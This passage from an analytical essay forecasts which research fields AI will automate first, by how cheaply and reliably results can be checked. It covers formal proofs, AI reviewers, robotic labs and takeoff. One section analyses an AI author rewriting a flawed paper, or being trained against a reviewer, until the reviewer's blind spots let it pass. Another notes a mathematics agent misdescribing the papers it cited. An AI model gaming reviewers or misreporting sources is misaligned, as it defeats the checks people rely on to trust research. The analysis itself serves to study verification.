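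An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then ranks the AI papers alongside published papers from leading economics journals by comparing two papers at a time. Its instructions favour new questions and credible causal methods, even when the paper finds no effect. Zampa (2026) collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April 2026 for *Following the Crowd*. On the Elo scale, used to rank chess players, the human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. Under the standard Elo formula, an average-scoring human paper would beat an average-scoring AI paper about 94% of the time. AI papers did better on topics that economists had already studied heavily, though this may partly reflect the judge's preference for familiar work.

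Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human economists worked on the same causal questions. Their median estimates were similar, but AI reviewers ranked all three AI systems above the humans, the reverse of the order in the APE tournament. The human work was probably of a lower standard than in that tournament, which uses papers that had already passed review at top journals. In both cases AI judged the quality of the work, and neither comparison established whether the estimated effects were true. According to the catalogue entry *Project APE*, the project disclaims any use of its papers for policy.

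Poor checking may not stop AI from taking over policy analysis, since it hasn't stopped people from producing and using it. Economists have published minimum-wage studies for decades without reaching agreement, and governments have set minimum wages throughout. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, but a legislature can raise the minimum wage based on a weak study or none at all.

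Many researchers already use AI, although most of this use falls short of automation. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% used agents that write and run analysis code. The agent users posted more working papers than comparable colleagues, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

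Checking also appears to hold back researchers who care about being right. *"Clever Hans" at Speed*, by DeLong, quotes the minimum-wage economist Arin Dube, who says that many researchers he knows have piles of AI-generated findings they have not released, because it would take a long time to have any confidence in them. Dube finds agents highly effective when there is a known result to reproduce or a test to pass. But a ministry or lobby group with a tight deadline may be more willing to release findings it has not checked.

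If governments accept AI-written policy reports without expert review, policy analysis will count as automated, perhaps earlier than drug discovery, contrary to a forecast that ranks fields by how easy their results are to check. People would have more policy advice without necessarily knowing more about which policies work. The forecast is more defensible if it covers only results that someone has reliably checked.

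### Policy analysis on the six measures

The four claims behind a policy recommendation differ as much as whole research fields do:

| Measure | Calculation | Cause | Effect elsewhere | Worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per check | Dollars of AI time or days of expert work | Tens of dollars to reanalyse old data, far more for a trial | The price of a new study | No amount buys a verdict |
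| Waiting time | Minutes to days | Hours for old data, years for a trial | Months to years | No fixed end |
| Parallel capacity | Thousands | Thousands of reanalyses, but few natural experiments | Limited by how many places try the policy | More opinions don't settle it |
| Error rates | Low with shared data and code | Hard to measure, because nobody sees the world without the policy | New studies can repeat old flaws | Undefined without agreed values |
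| Resistance to gaming | High if agents can't see the published answer | Low for old data, high for randomised trials | High if researchers fix the analysis in advance | Low, since advocates can choose which outcomes to count |
| Coverage | Only the calculation | One place, one period and the chosen outcomes | Only the conditions tested | The whole question |

AI should therefore take over the reproduction of published calculations long before it can reliably establish what a new policy will do. It should also make faster progress on policies that can be tested quickly and repeatedly against a goal most people accept. A tax office can test whether a reminder letter gets more people to pay on time by sending it to 10,000 randomly chosen taxpayers and counting the payments a month later. Few people would dispute the goal, and the office can test a new letter the next month. A state that raises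 its minimum wage gets one result after several years, and its voters may still disagree about whether the result was good.

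## Whether AI can make checking cheaper

AI could make checking cheaper in three ways: by restating claims so that a program can check them, by reviewing results in place of human experts, and by simulating experiments or running them with robots. Each would help different fields, so the predicted order of automation could change.

Cheaper checks would also make extra ideas more valuable. Tom Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) uses a standard search model in which a researcher has several ideas and pays a fixed price to find out what each is worth. The best strategy is to stop checking once an idea's value exceeds a threshold, which is lower when checks cost more. Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1 million. If a check costs $5,000, having 20 ideas instead of 2 raises the expected gain, net of checking costs, from $657,000 to $895,000. If a check costs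 $320,000, the gain rises only from $197,000 to $200,000.

### Proofs about software

Programmers have long been able to prove that software meets a specification, but the work was too expensive for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and that proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a working day per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof, so companies put up with them.

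In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude went beyond the tested inputs by writing proofs that the code wouldn't crash on any input under 64 MB, which the proof assistant Rocq then checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, at 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found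 bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The few weeks that Claude's proofs took can't be compared fairly with the 20 person-years for seL4, because Claude's proofs establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that a program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that turned every picture black could pass. Claude's proofs also assume a single-threaded program on one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory.

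Other projects give a better idea of the savings. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a task that had previously taken three specialists five months. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proof that the translations were faithful. People spent about two days on it, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The figures for both projects come from people who build such tools, but even if the true savings were a tenth as large, many more programs would be worth verifying.

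People still have work to do when AI checks code. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code used 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the instructions in the compiled program behind Signal's encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people first set the project's scope, and the agents later flagged 1% of the code for human review.

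### Assumptions that no proof can check

A proof about software covers the program and the machine it runs on only as they are described. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the program needs to run. Will Wilson, the head of the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults.

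The specification may also leave out something important. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. AI can draft specifications too, but two leaders of the verification company Proofcraft warn that this can give developers a false sense of security. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

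Outside software and mathematics, the assumptions often need the most checking. For the other sciences, *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes that an AI agent list its assumptions about the world and derive a conclusion from them in Lean. Lean would check the derivation, and a scientist would read only the assumptions and the conclusion.

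They tried this on four small problems, including when to add salt to heating water and how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Two AI agents each solved all four. The eight final proofs had 2,277 lines in total, and people had to read 292 of them (13%). But the scientist often rejected the first version, and one fish-counting problem took six rounds of human review.

The coffee problem shows why those lines need a person. If the room is at 20 °C and the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by 3% a minute, the coffee reaches 60 °C after about 18 minutes. At 6% a minute, it takes about 9. Lean would accept a proof of either answer, since each follows from its assumption. Finding out which is right requires measuring the coffee's temperature. Scientific theories pose a further problem, because observations support a theory without logically implying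 it. Medvedev and colleagues can prove a conclusion from data only by first assuming a model of how the data arose, such as a probability distribution.

The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of the work saved. In the minimum-wage example, Lean could easily confirm the arithmetic, but economists could argue for decades about the one-line assumption of what employment would have been without the policy. Machine-checked proofs will help most in software, cryptography, circuit design and theoretical work, where long derivations make up much of the checking. In medicine and policy, they can remove calculation errors but can't replace a trial.

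### How good AI reviewers are

AI can also review work written in ordinary language or code, without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes Anthropic tests in which models had to find an input that triggered each of 21 known software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) succeeded on one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) on 15.

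Some of this improvement may come from memory, since newer models recognised many of the older bugs by description. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found none, one and five. Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also stated the rule that the code broke. Specifying what a program should do therefore helps AI reviewers even when nobody attempts a proof.

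Evidence from other fields is mixed. Litvak's best AI reviewer caught most of the errors planted in psychology papers. But Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when grading them.

Nobody was trying to get the errors in these tests past the reviewer. A reviewer that does well on them can still fail against an author who optimises for approval. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of flawed papers, and an AI system keeps rewriting one flawed paper until it passes. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 versions and 92% after 50. Training an author model against the reviewer is even more dangerous, because the model can learn which kinds of flaw the reviewer overlooks.

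Optimisation can also destroy the clues that made a reviewer accurate. In another of Tom Cunningham's models, readers see only the sum of a work's quality and its polish. When polish takes effort, good work tends to have more of it, so judging by appearance works fairly well. Once polish takes almost no effort with AI, bad work has it too, and appearance becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

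### When reviewers share a blind spot

Asking several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a field receives 1,000 wrong results, each AI reviewer misses 20% of them, and a result must pass every review. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a second review cuts the number of wrong results that pass from 200 to 40. Now suppose that 150 of the 1,000 contain a kind of error that none of the reviewers can see, and that the reviewers err independently on the other 850. Each still misses 20% overall, but repeated review barely helps:

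| Number of reviews | Wrong results passed, independent errors | Wrong results passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 153 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 |
| 10 | Practically none | 150 |

The problem is worse if the author has the same blind spot. Suppose the AI system that wrote the 1,000 wrong results reviews them and discards the 800 it recognizes as wrong. A second reviewer of the same kind would catch only 47 of the remaining 200, or 24%, even though it catches 80% of wrong results in general. Its accuracy on ordinary errors would badly overstate how many of the remaining errors it would catch.

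Real AI reviewers share some errors, as Litvak's and Iyengar's results show. Using different kinds of checker should help. Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be in another version written in a different programming language. But a single proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers, as Ramana Kumar showed after the false Collatz "disproof". Checkers with independent errors therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against someone searching for a way past all of them.

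### Pointing out errors for experts to confirm

A reviewer is more useful if it names a specific error, because an expert can then check one step instead of a whole paper. In OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, one AI component repeatedly splits a solution into smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. Another checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if at least one error meets both conditions.

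The second component's task is easier than judging a whole solution. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, the researchers measured how well the same model ranked wrong cases above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific proposed errors.

The saving in expert time depends on how many solutions are right. If 1% are, experts without any filter have to read 100 for each right one. At the measured rejection rates, with 5% of right solutions wrongly rejected, they would read roughly this many:

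| Filter | Competition problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated AI votes | 65 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 32 | 45 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second component | 12 | 40 |

Even in the best case, 11 of every 12 solutions that reach the experts are wrong, so the filter reduces the experts' work but doesn't replace them. The researchers used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, and stronger ones may do better. They also chose the cut-off for rejection using known answers, whereas a field would have to estimate it from a sample of solutions that experts had graded. In real research, OSVerify helped another AI system prove three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a major area of mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs.

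Confirming the errors AI finds can itself become the bottleneck. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible security flaws. By May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, and 91% were real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The firms probably did not receive a random sample, so the other 21,119 may contain many more false alarms. Developers had fixed only 97 flaws. The model also judged severity poorly, overstating it for 13 of the 27 flaws with independent ratings and understating it for one.

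AI reviewers will probably help most where someone can quickly confirm a suspected error, by running a program on an input that crashes it, checking one line of a proof or repeating a calculation on shared data. They can also spot a faulty statistical test in a drug study. But even if the study contains no mistakes, a reviewer can't tell whether the drug will work in a larger trial.

### Simulators and robotic laboratories

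Physical questions need measurements, or a simulation good enough to replace them. Simulators are fast and cheap to run, but they miss any effect their designers left out. The resulting errors matter more when a search covers many designs. Suppose a simulator's errors are as large as the real differences between designs, and both follow a bell curve. Then, on average, half of the best-scoring design's apparent advantage over the average design is error, however many designs the search covers. A company that simulates a million designs instead of a hundred still gets a better one, but the gap between that design's simulated and real performance is also larger.

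Robots make real measurements, and they can work around the clock. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, looking for a better mixture of chemicals for producing hydrogen with light. But the search had ten variables, and trying only three values of each would take 59,049 experiments, or nearly two years at that pace, so the robot also needed software that chose its next experiments well.

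The gap between simulation and measurement is much larger for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals. That year the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make 58 predicted compounds in 17 days and reportedly made 41. At that rate, one such laboratory would take about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's crystals. More laboratories could do it sooner, but they would need more robots, furnaces and raw materials.

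Other chemists soon disputed the A-Lab's 41 successes. The robots mixed and heated the powders without difficulty, but the weak step was identifying what came out of the furnace. The A-Lab shone X-rays at each product and recorded the angles at which they scattered, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software then compared this pattern with the one expected for the target compound. Because nobody had made the targets before, the expected patterns came from the same kind of computer model that had predicted the compounds.

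That model placed each element at its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, which can produce almost the same pattern. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. They also found other faults in the analysis and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

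The A-Lab is a physical example of a shared blind spot, since neither the prediction nor the check accounted for disorder. Ding and colleagues conclude that such laboratories must identify their products reliably to succeed. Better X-ray software, a second measuring technique or an expert's review of each pattern could have helped, though expert review would have made the expert the bottleneck again.

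Robotic laboratories will speed up fields with short experiments and unambiguous measurements, such as testing catalysts or measuring how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They do not help economists study the effects of minimum wages. They also do little for drug trials, because researchers have to wait for patients to complete the treatment period, unless they first validate a surrogate outcome that can be measured sooner.

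### False confidence or better referees

Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI "manufactures false confidence", because the AI doing the checking has the same blind spots. Tom Cunningham is more hopeful. He suggests that models may be relatively better at refereeing papers than at writing them, and expects people to publish documents with a checklist in which several AI models confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. Reputation would then matter less for an unknown researcher with a good result.

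Both could be right, since a model may judge papers better than it writes them and still miss the same 15% of errors every time. Neither side has measured its claim. The bug tests show AI reviewers improving quickly but do not compare this with how quickly the same models improved at writing correct code.

Cunningham distinguishes properties that people's judgement settles from properties that depend on the world. Readability is the first kind, so agreement among models trained on people's judgements is reasonable evidence that a text is readable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a medicine works, because three models that have read the same mistaken studies may all approve the same mistaken claim.

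A field could measure how much its AI reviewers' errors overlap by giving them 1,000 results known to be wrong. If two reviewers each miss 200 and their errors are independent, they should miss about 40 of the same ones. If they miss 150 of the same ones, the second reviewer catches only 50 of the errors the first missed. Mathematicians can build such a test easily, because Lean can confirm that a statement is false once someone has formally proved its negation, but drug developers have to wait for trials to show which results are wrong. AI reviewers may therefore improve fastest in fields that already have good checks, which would widen the gap between those fields and the rest.

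## The predicted order and how well it fits the record

AI is making some checks cheaper, but costs still differ enormously between fields. A reliable comparison of two optimizers in small training runs costs $430, so $1 million pays for about 2,300 of them. The same amount covers less than 0.5% of the cost of an average phase 3 drug trial. Cost is only one of the six measures that a forecast has to combine.

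### Scoring the fields

The table scores each part of a field from 1 to 5 on six measures. A 5 means the measure hardly limits the field, and a 1 means it is a severe obstacle. The scores are rough judgements based on evidence from each field. The last column is the product of the six scores.

| Part of a field | Money | Waiting time | Parallel capacity | Few errors | Resistance to gaming | Coverage | Product |
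|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9,375 |
| Repeating policy calculations | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Digital chip design, up to tape-out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,728 |
| Metric-driven machine-learning research | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1,280 |
| Molecule design | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 432 |
| Chip manufacturing research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 384 |
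| Open-ended machine-learning research | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 192 |
| Proof of drug benefit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Policy judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Only the order of the products is meaningful, so a field with a product of 400 isn't twice as easy to automate as one with 200. Multiplying the scores makes it hard for a strength on one measure to compensate for a severe weakness on another. A drug trial, for example, is a very reliable check but a slow one. Adding the scores instead would put proof of drug benefit ahead of open-ended machine-learning research, by 16 points to 15.

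AI should therefore automate formal mathematics first, followed by digital chip design and metric-driven machine-learning research, then molecule design, then open-ended machine-learning research. Proving that drugs benefit patients and making policy judgements come last. Repeating published policy calculations ranks second but is a small part of policy analysis.

Several fields have close scores. Fixed seeds and strict rules make training contests harder to game, and an extra point for this would move metric-driven machine-learning research ahead of chip design. If drug companies could run many more trials at once, an extra point for parallel capacity would tie proof of drug benefit with open-ended machine-learning research. No one-point change would move formal mathematics from first place or policy judgement from last.

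Catalini and colleagues' cost formula is a reason to give waiting time more weight, but counting it three times in the product changes little. Metric-driven machine-learning research moves just ahead of chip design, and proof of drug benefit falls further behind every field except policy judgement.

Counting coverage three times changes the order much more. Molecule design drops from fifth place to eighth, behind proof of drug benefit, because a test on cells covers little of what patients want from a drug. Repeating policy calculations drops from second to seventh. The right weight for coverage depends on what people mean by a result. Most of what the cell test misses matters to a patient but not to a chemist who wants a molecule that binds to a protein.

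So far, the record can test the predicted order only for the fields expected to be automated first. Mathematicians accept machine-checked theorems as true, and AI agents hold some training-speed records. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI across the disciplines, also finds some of the clearest evidence of progress in mathematics and computer science. In commercial chip design, molecule design and drug trials, the share of accepted results that AI produces without expert help is at or near zero, so the record cannot show which is ahead.

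Chip design is the main exception to the predicted order. It scores slightly higher than metric-driven machine-learning research, yet experts still approve commercial designs. The likely reason is that the six measures leave out the cost of a mistake, which is far higher for a chip company that has to buy new masks than for a machine-learning team that wastes some computing time. Adding this cost as a seventh measure would move machine-learning research ahead of chip design.

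### What other forecasters expect

The earliest of four published forecasts is *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025) by Karthik Duraisamy, who works on turbulence. Duraisamy divides the obstacles to progress into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure, and verification and regulation. AI mainly helps with the first two. Duraisamy guesses that these two make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which by Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10-fold. In commercial aviation, AI might address 30% of the bottleneck, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4-fold. Duraisamy gives no percentages for drugs and materials but expects years of synthesis and testing to slow progress there.

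These limits are much less certain for mathematics than for aviation. If the true share in mathematics were 95% instead of 90%, the limit would double from 10-fold to 20-fold. Raising aviation's share by the same five points would raise its limit only from 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Duraisamy also warns that the shares could change once AI passes some threshold of ability.

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey published in May 2026, ranks fields by how independently AI can work in them. Its scale runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where AI completes whole projects alone. At level 2, AI does substantial work and people verify it. At level 3, AI leads, and people step in mainly when something unusual happens. The survey places the computational and formal sciences highest. Physics, chemistry, materials science and parts of biology are in the middle, and medicine, economics and the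 Earth sciences are lowest.

The survey found no field that had convincingly reached level 3. The proofs that AI produced later in 2026 arguably come close for individual theorems, since Lean can check every step without a person's help. But people still chose most of the problems and judged how much the answers mattered.

In September 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that progress would be "highly jagged". They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check results, led by mathematics and theoretical computer science. Their examples of slow fields extend beyond medicine. Testing a drought-resistant crop takes one or more growing seasons in different climates. Particle physicists need time on a shared machine that took years to build, and climate researchers can't test an intervention on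 the whole planet without affecting the real climate. But checks can also become much cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, fell by several orders of magnitude.

The main disagreement comes from a book chapter by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), also called *AI in Science*. They expect AI to help most where data are plentiful and least where scientists have to rely on judgement. They therefore expect biology and medicine to gain more than theoretical physics, even though a biologist's experiments take far longer to check than a physicist's algebra.

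Their model explains why. It describes scientific productivity as

productivity = question generation × idea generation × design quality × testing speed.

Design quality is the chance that a tested design works. If AI makes each candidate drug ten times as likely to succeed, scientists need a tenth as many tests per success, so productivity rises tenfold even if each test takes as long as before. The forecast based on how hard results are to check assumes that AI won't improve candidates this much in fields with slow tests. In the small sample so far, AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 2 at about the normal rate, which supports that assumption.

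The chapter also contains some evidence for a checking bottleneck. It cites a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists, who validated and interpreted its predictions. AI can therefore make a field much more productive without automating it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl forecast productivity and assume that human judgement will remain essential for perhaps ten years, so biology could gain more than mathematics by their measure and still be automated much later.

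The four forecasts agree that mathematics suits AI in at least some respects, but this is weak evidence because AI was already visibly doing well in mathematics and programming when they were written. Duraisamy deserves the most credit, for writing before the major results of 2026. The real predictions are the forecasts for slower fields, which disagree with each other.

### Other explanations for the same order

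Mathematics and programming both have results that are easy to check, but they also share other features, any of which could explain why they came first. People have written a great deal about both, AI companies have reasons to work on them, and neither needs a laboratory. Cases where these explanations make different predictions would help tell them apart.

AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, while Stanford HAI reports that AI's impact on the social sciences has been slower to emerge. If the amount of written material decided the order, economics would have moved before formal proof, because economists have published on the minimum wage for decades, whereas mathematicians have formalised only a tiny part of their literature.

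One reason is that a good check can make up for scarce records. Ding and colleagues describe systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements, search for proofs, and train on those that a proof assistant accepts. Some systems also invent their own conjectures and learn from the ones they prove. Economists can't produce reliable training examples this way, because no program can check whether a causal claim is true.

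Written records still matter, since models learned much of their mathematics from ordinary prose. They can also be decisive when a good answer is easy to confirm. In late 2026 the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. According to Inc. Russia, the model named a French viscount within 22 minutes, helped by a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries then requested the archival documents and found a diary entry in which the viscount described making one of the drawings. Few historical questions have answers that archives can confirm so clearly.

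Access to records doesn't by itself make a model's claims accurate. The Decoder reports that web search greatly reduced the number of obviously invented sources cited by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. But the agent then sometimes misdescribed the real papers it cited.

Commercial incentives would favour drugs over pure mathematics, because a successful medicine can earn billions and a theorem usually earns nothing. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-out that designs drugs, has 17 molecules in development, but none has become a medicine. Meanwhile, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematics questions in one day. More money can pay for more drug trials, but researchers still have to wait for patients to respond.

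This comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial explanation. The same article suggests that AI companies work on science mainly because it is the best way to improve their models. Mathematics may therefore be commercially valuable to them because its answers are easy to check and useful for training. If so, commercial incentives and easy checking both favor mathematics, and we can't use its record to separate their effects.

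Chip design doesn't separate the two explanations well either. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) estimates that chip-design tools are a $10–100 billion industry and describes their checks as "a fast, exact loop over a hard search", so both explanations predict early automation. Experts still approve commercial chips, which counts somewhat against both explanations and again suggests that the consequences of a mistake matter.

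A third explanation is that AI first takes over work that needs no physical labour. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that highly digitised fields will change sooner than those that depend on difficult physical manipulation, fieldwork or dealing with people. This explanation and the one based on checking make different predictions about theoretical physics, which needs no laboratory but often has no quick check, and robotic chemistry, which needs a laboratory but can give answers within days.

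In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper proposing a new approach to quantum gravity, after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that reactions were mixed and that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim objected to problems the AI had introduced. No program could settle the dispute. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) explains that a computer can rerun a numerical result, but experts have to judge where a physical approximation is valid.

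The same difficulty affects experimental physicists who analyse data entirely on computers. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that agents can get statistically plausible results from incorrect physics. As the agents' analyses grow more complex, checking one can become as hard as writing it.

In chemistry, Google DeepMind and the start-up Molecule.one used AI to develop a new way of making carbon–carbon bonds, which chemists often need when building drug molecules. Inc. Russia reports that the AI planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Most of the first reactions failed. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

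The chemists therefore had measured results within a month, despite the physical work. This is only modest evidence for the checking explanation, because people steered both projects and physicists had little more than a week to assess the quantum gravity paper before the reports appeared. Physical labour also makes many checks slower and more expensive, so the two explanations overlap.

Machine-learning research allows a cleaner comparison because its metric-driven and open-ended projects draw on the same literature, serve the same companies and need no laboratory. They differ mainly in how easily the results can be scored. AI agents closed most of the gap to the human record in a training contest, but the experts who had posed two open research questions rejected the agents' papers on both. None of the three rival explanations accounts for this difference in performance, although the need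 for new ideas might, as Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method suggested.

### Where AI agents are busiest

Ding and colleagues find that much of the research on autonomous agents relies on the weaker checks in the lower half of their ladder, such as proxy scores and evaluations by other models. This seems at first to contradict the forecast, because AI appears to be used most where checking is poor.

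The mismatch is less surprising because such systems are easy to build. An agent that writes a paper and uses another model to review it needs no laboratory or formal proof. Weak checks also reject fewer papers, which can increase output. The sample centres on AI and machine-learning research, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, shows that AI can write whole papers before it can run experiments reliably. IO+ reports that in an independent evaluation, 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors. Even so, one AI-generated manuscript scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at a workshop of a leading AI conference.

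Which field comes first therefore depends on what people count. Suppose AI agents write 10,000 papers in a field where other models review them, and prove 300 theorems in mathematics, where Lean checks the proofs. The first field then has about 33 times as many results. If 5% of its papers are correct, it also has more correct results than mathematics, 500 to 300. But nobody knows which 500 are correct, and experts would have to read all 10,000 papers to find them.

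Larger counts of AI use have a similar weakness. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed more than 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024. It counted papers that used AI as a research method, which includes older techniques such as image classification as well as language models. This use grew exponentially after 2015 but was concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science. AI-based papers were also retracted substantially more often than others.

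The difference in retractions disappeared in computer science and some other parts of the physical sciences and engineering. Easier checking might explain this, since other researchers can often rerun a program before a bad result spreads. But retraction rates also depend on how willing journals are to withdraw papers, and the study did not test why the difference disappeared. Its data end in 2024, before agents could do much research on their own, so they provide little evidence about automation.

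Counting papers would favour fields where AI can publish easily. The automated share avoids this problem as long as acceptance standards stay the same. If journals began to accept papers on an AI reviewer's recommendation alone, the share would rise sharply without any improvement in the research.

### What would count against the forecast

Policy judgement can't provide much of a test. Its automated share stays at zero as long as only people can check the results, and governments could raise it simply by dropping expert review. Several observations in other fields before the end of 2028 would be real evidence against the forecast:

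- AI systems still solve only a few percent of the open problems that experts have stated in Lean, even with much larger budgets. Good ideas would then limit mathematics far more than checking does.
- Reviewers who don't know which papers AI wrote accept its open-ended machine-learning research as often as human work, with every failed attempt counted, while people still set most training-speed records.
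- Chipmakers trust AI to run manufacturing research without expert approval before they trust it with small digital blocks, such as adders.
- AI-discovered drugs pass phase 2 far more often than others. At a normal rate of 30%, about 9 of 30 drugs would pass, and the probability of 18 or more passing by chance is less than one in a thousand. Such a result would suggest that better candidates can make up for slow tests, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model allows.

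The most informative test would be to give a field a better way to check results and see whether AI's share of accepted results rises. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes extending formal verification to areas of science with mathematical reasoning, such as thermodynamics and chemical kinetics. Most of these areas have almost no library of machine-checked results. If researchers built one for chemical kinetics, they could compare AI's progress there with its progress in a similar area without one. The written records, commercial incentives and laboratory work would stay much the same. If AI's share of accepted theoretical results rose no faster in chemical kinetics than in the other area, the forecast would lose much of its support.

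## What uneven progress would mean for AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed depends mainly on progress in the few fields whose results make AI better. AI could improve very quickly while drug trials still take years, provided that AI research is easy to check. If it is hard to check, AI could prove thousands of theorems without improving any faster than it does now.

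### Which fields feed back into AI

Advances in machine-learning research feed back into AI faster than advances in other fields. A developer can use a better training method to build its next model, then use that model for research almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the largest training runs can take three months or more. At that pace, a developer that trained every model from scratch, one after another, would get at most four generations a year. Improving an existing model through post-training can be quicker.

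Improvements in chip design take years to speed up AI development. Faster chips let developers run more AI and more experiments, but only after factories make them and data centres install them. If designing a chip takes two years and making and installing it takes one more, instant design would still leave a one-year wait.

Automating mathematics would speed up AI progress only a little, because most theorems don't make models better, though better algorithms sometimes do. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also improved a chip circuit, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Mathematics problems are also useful for training models.

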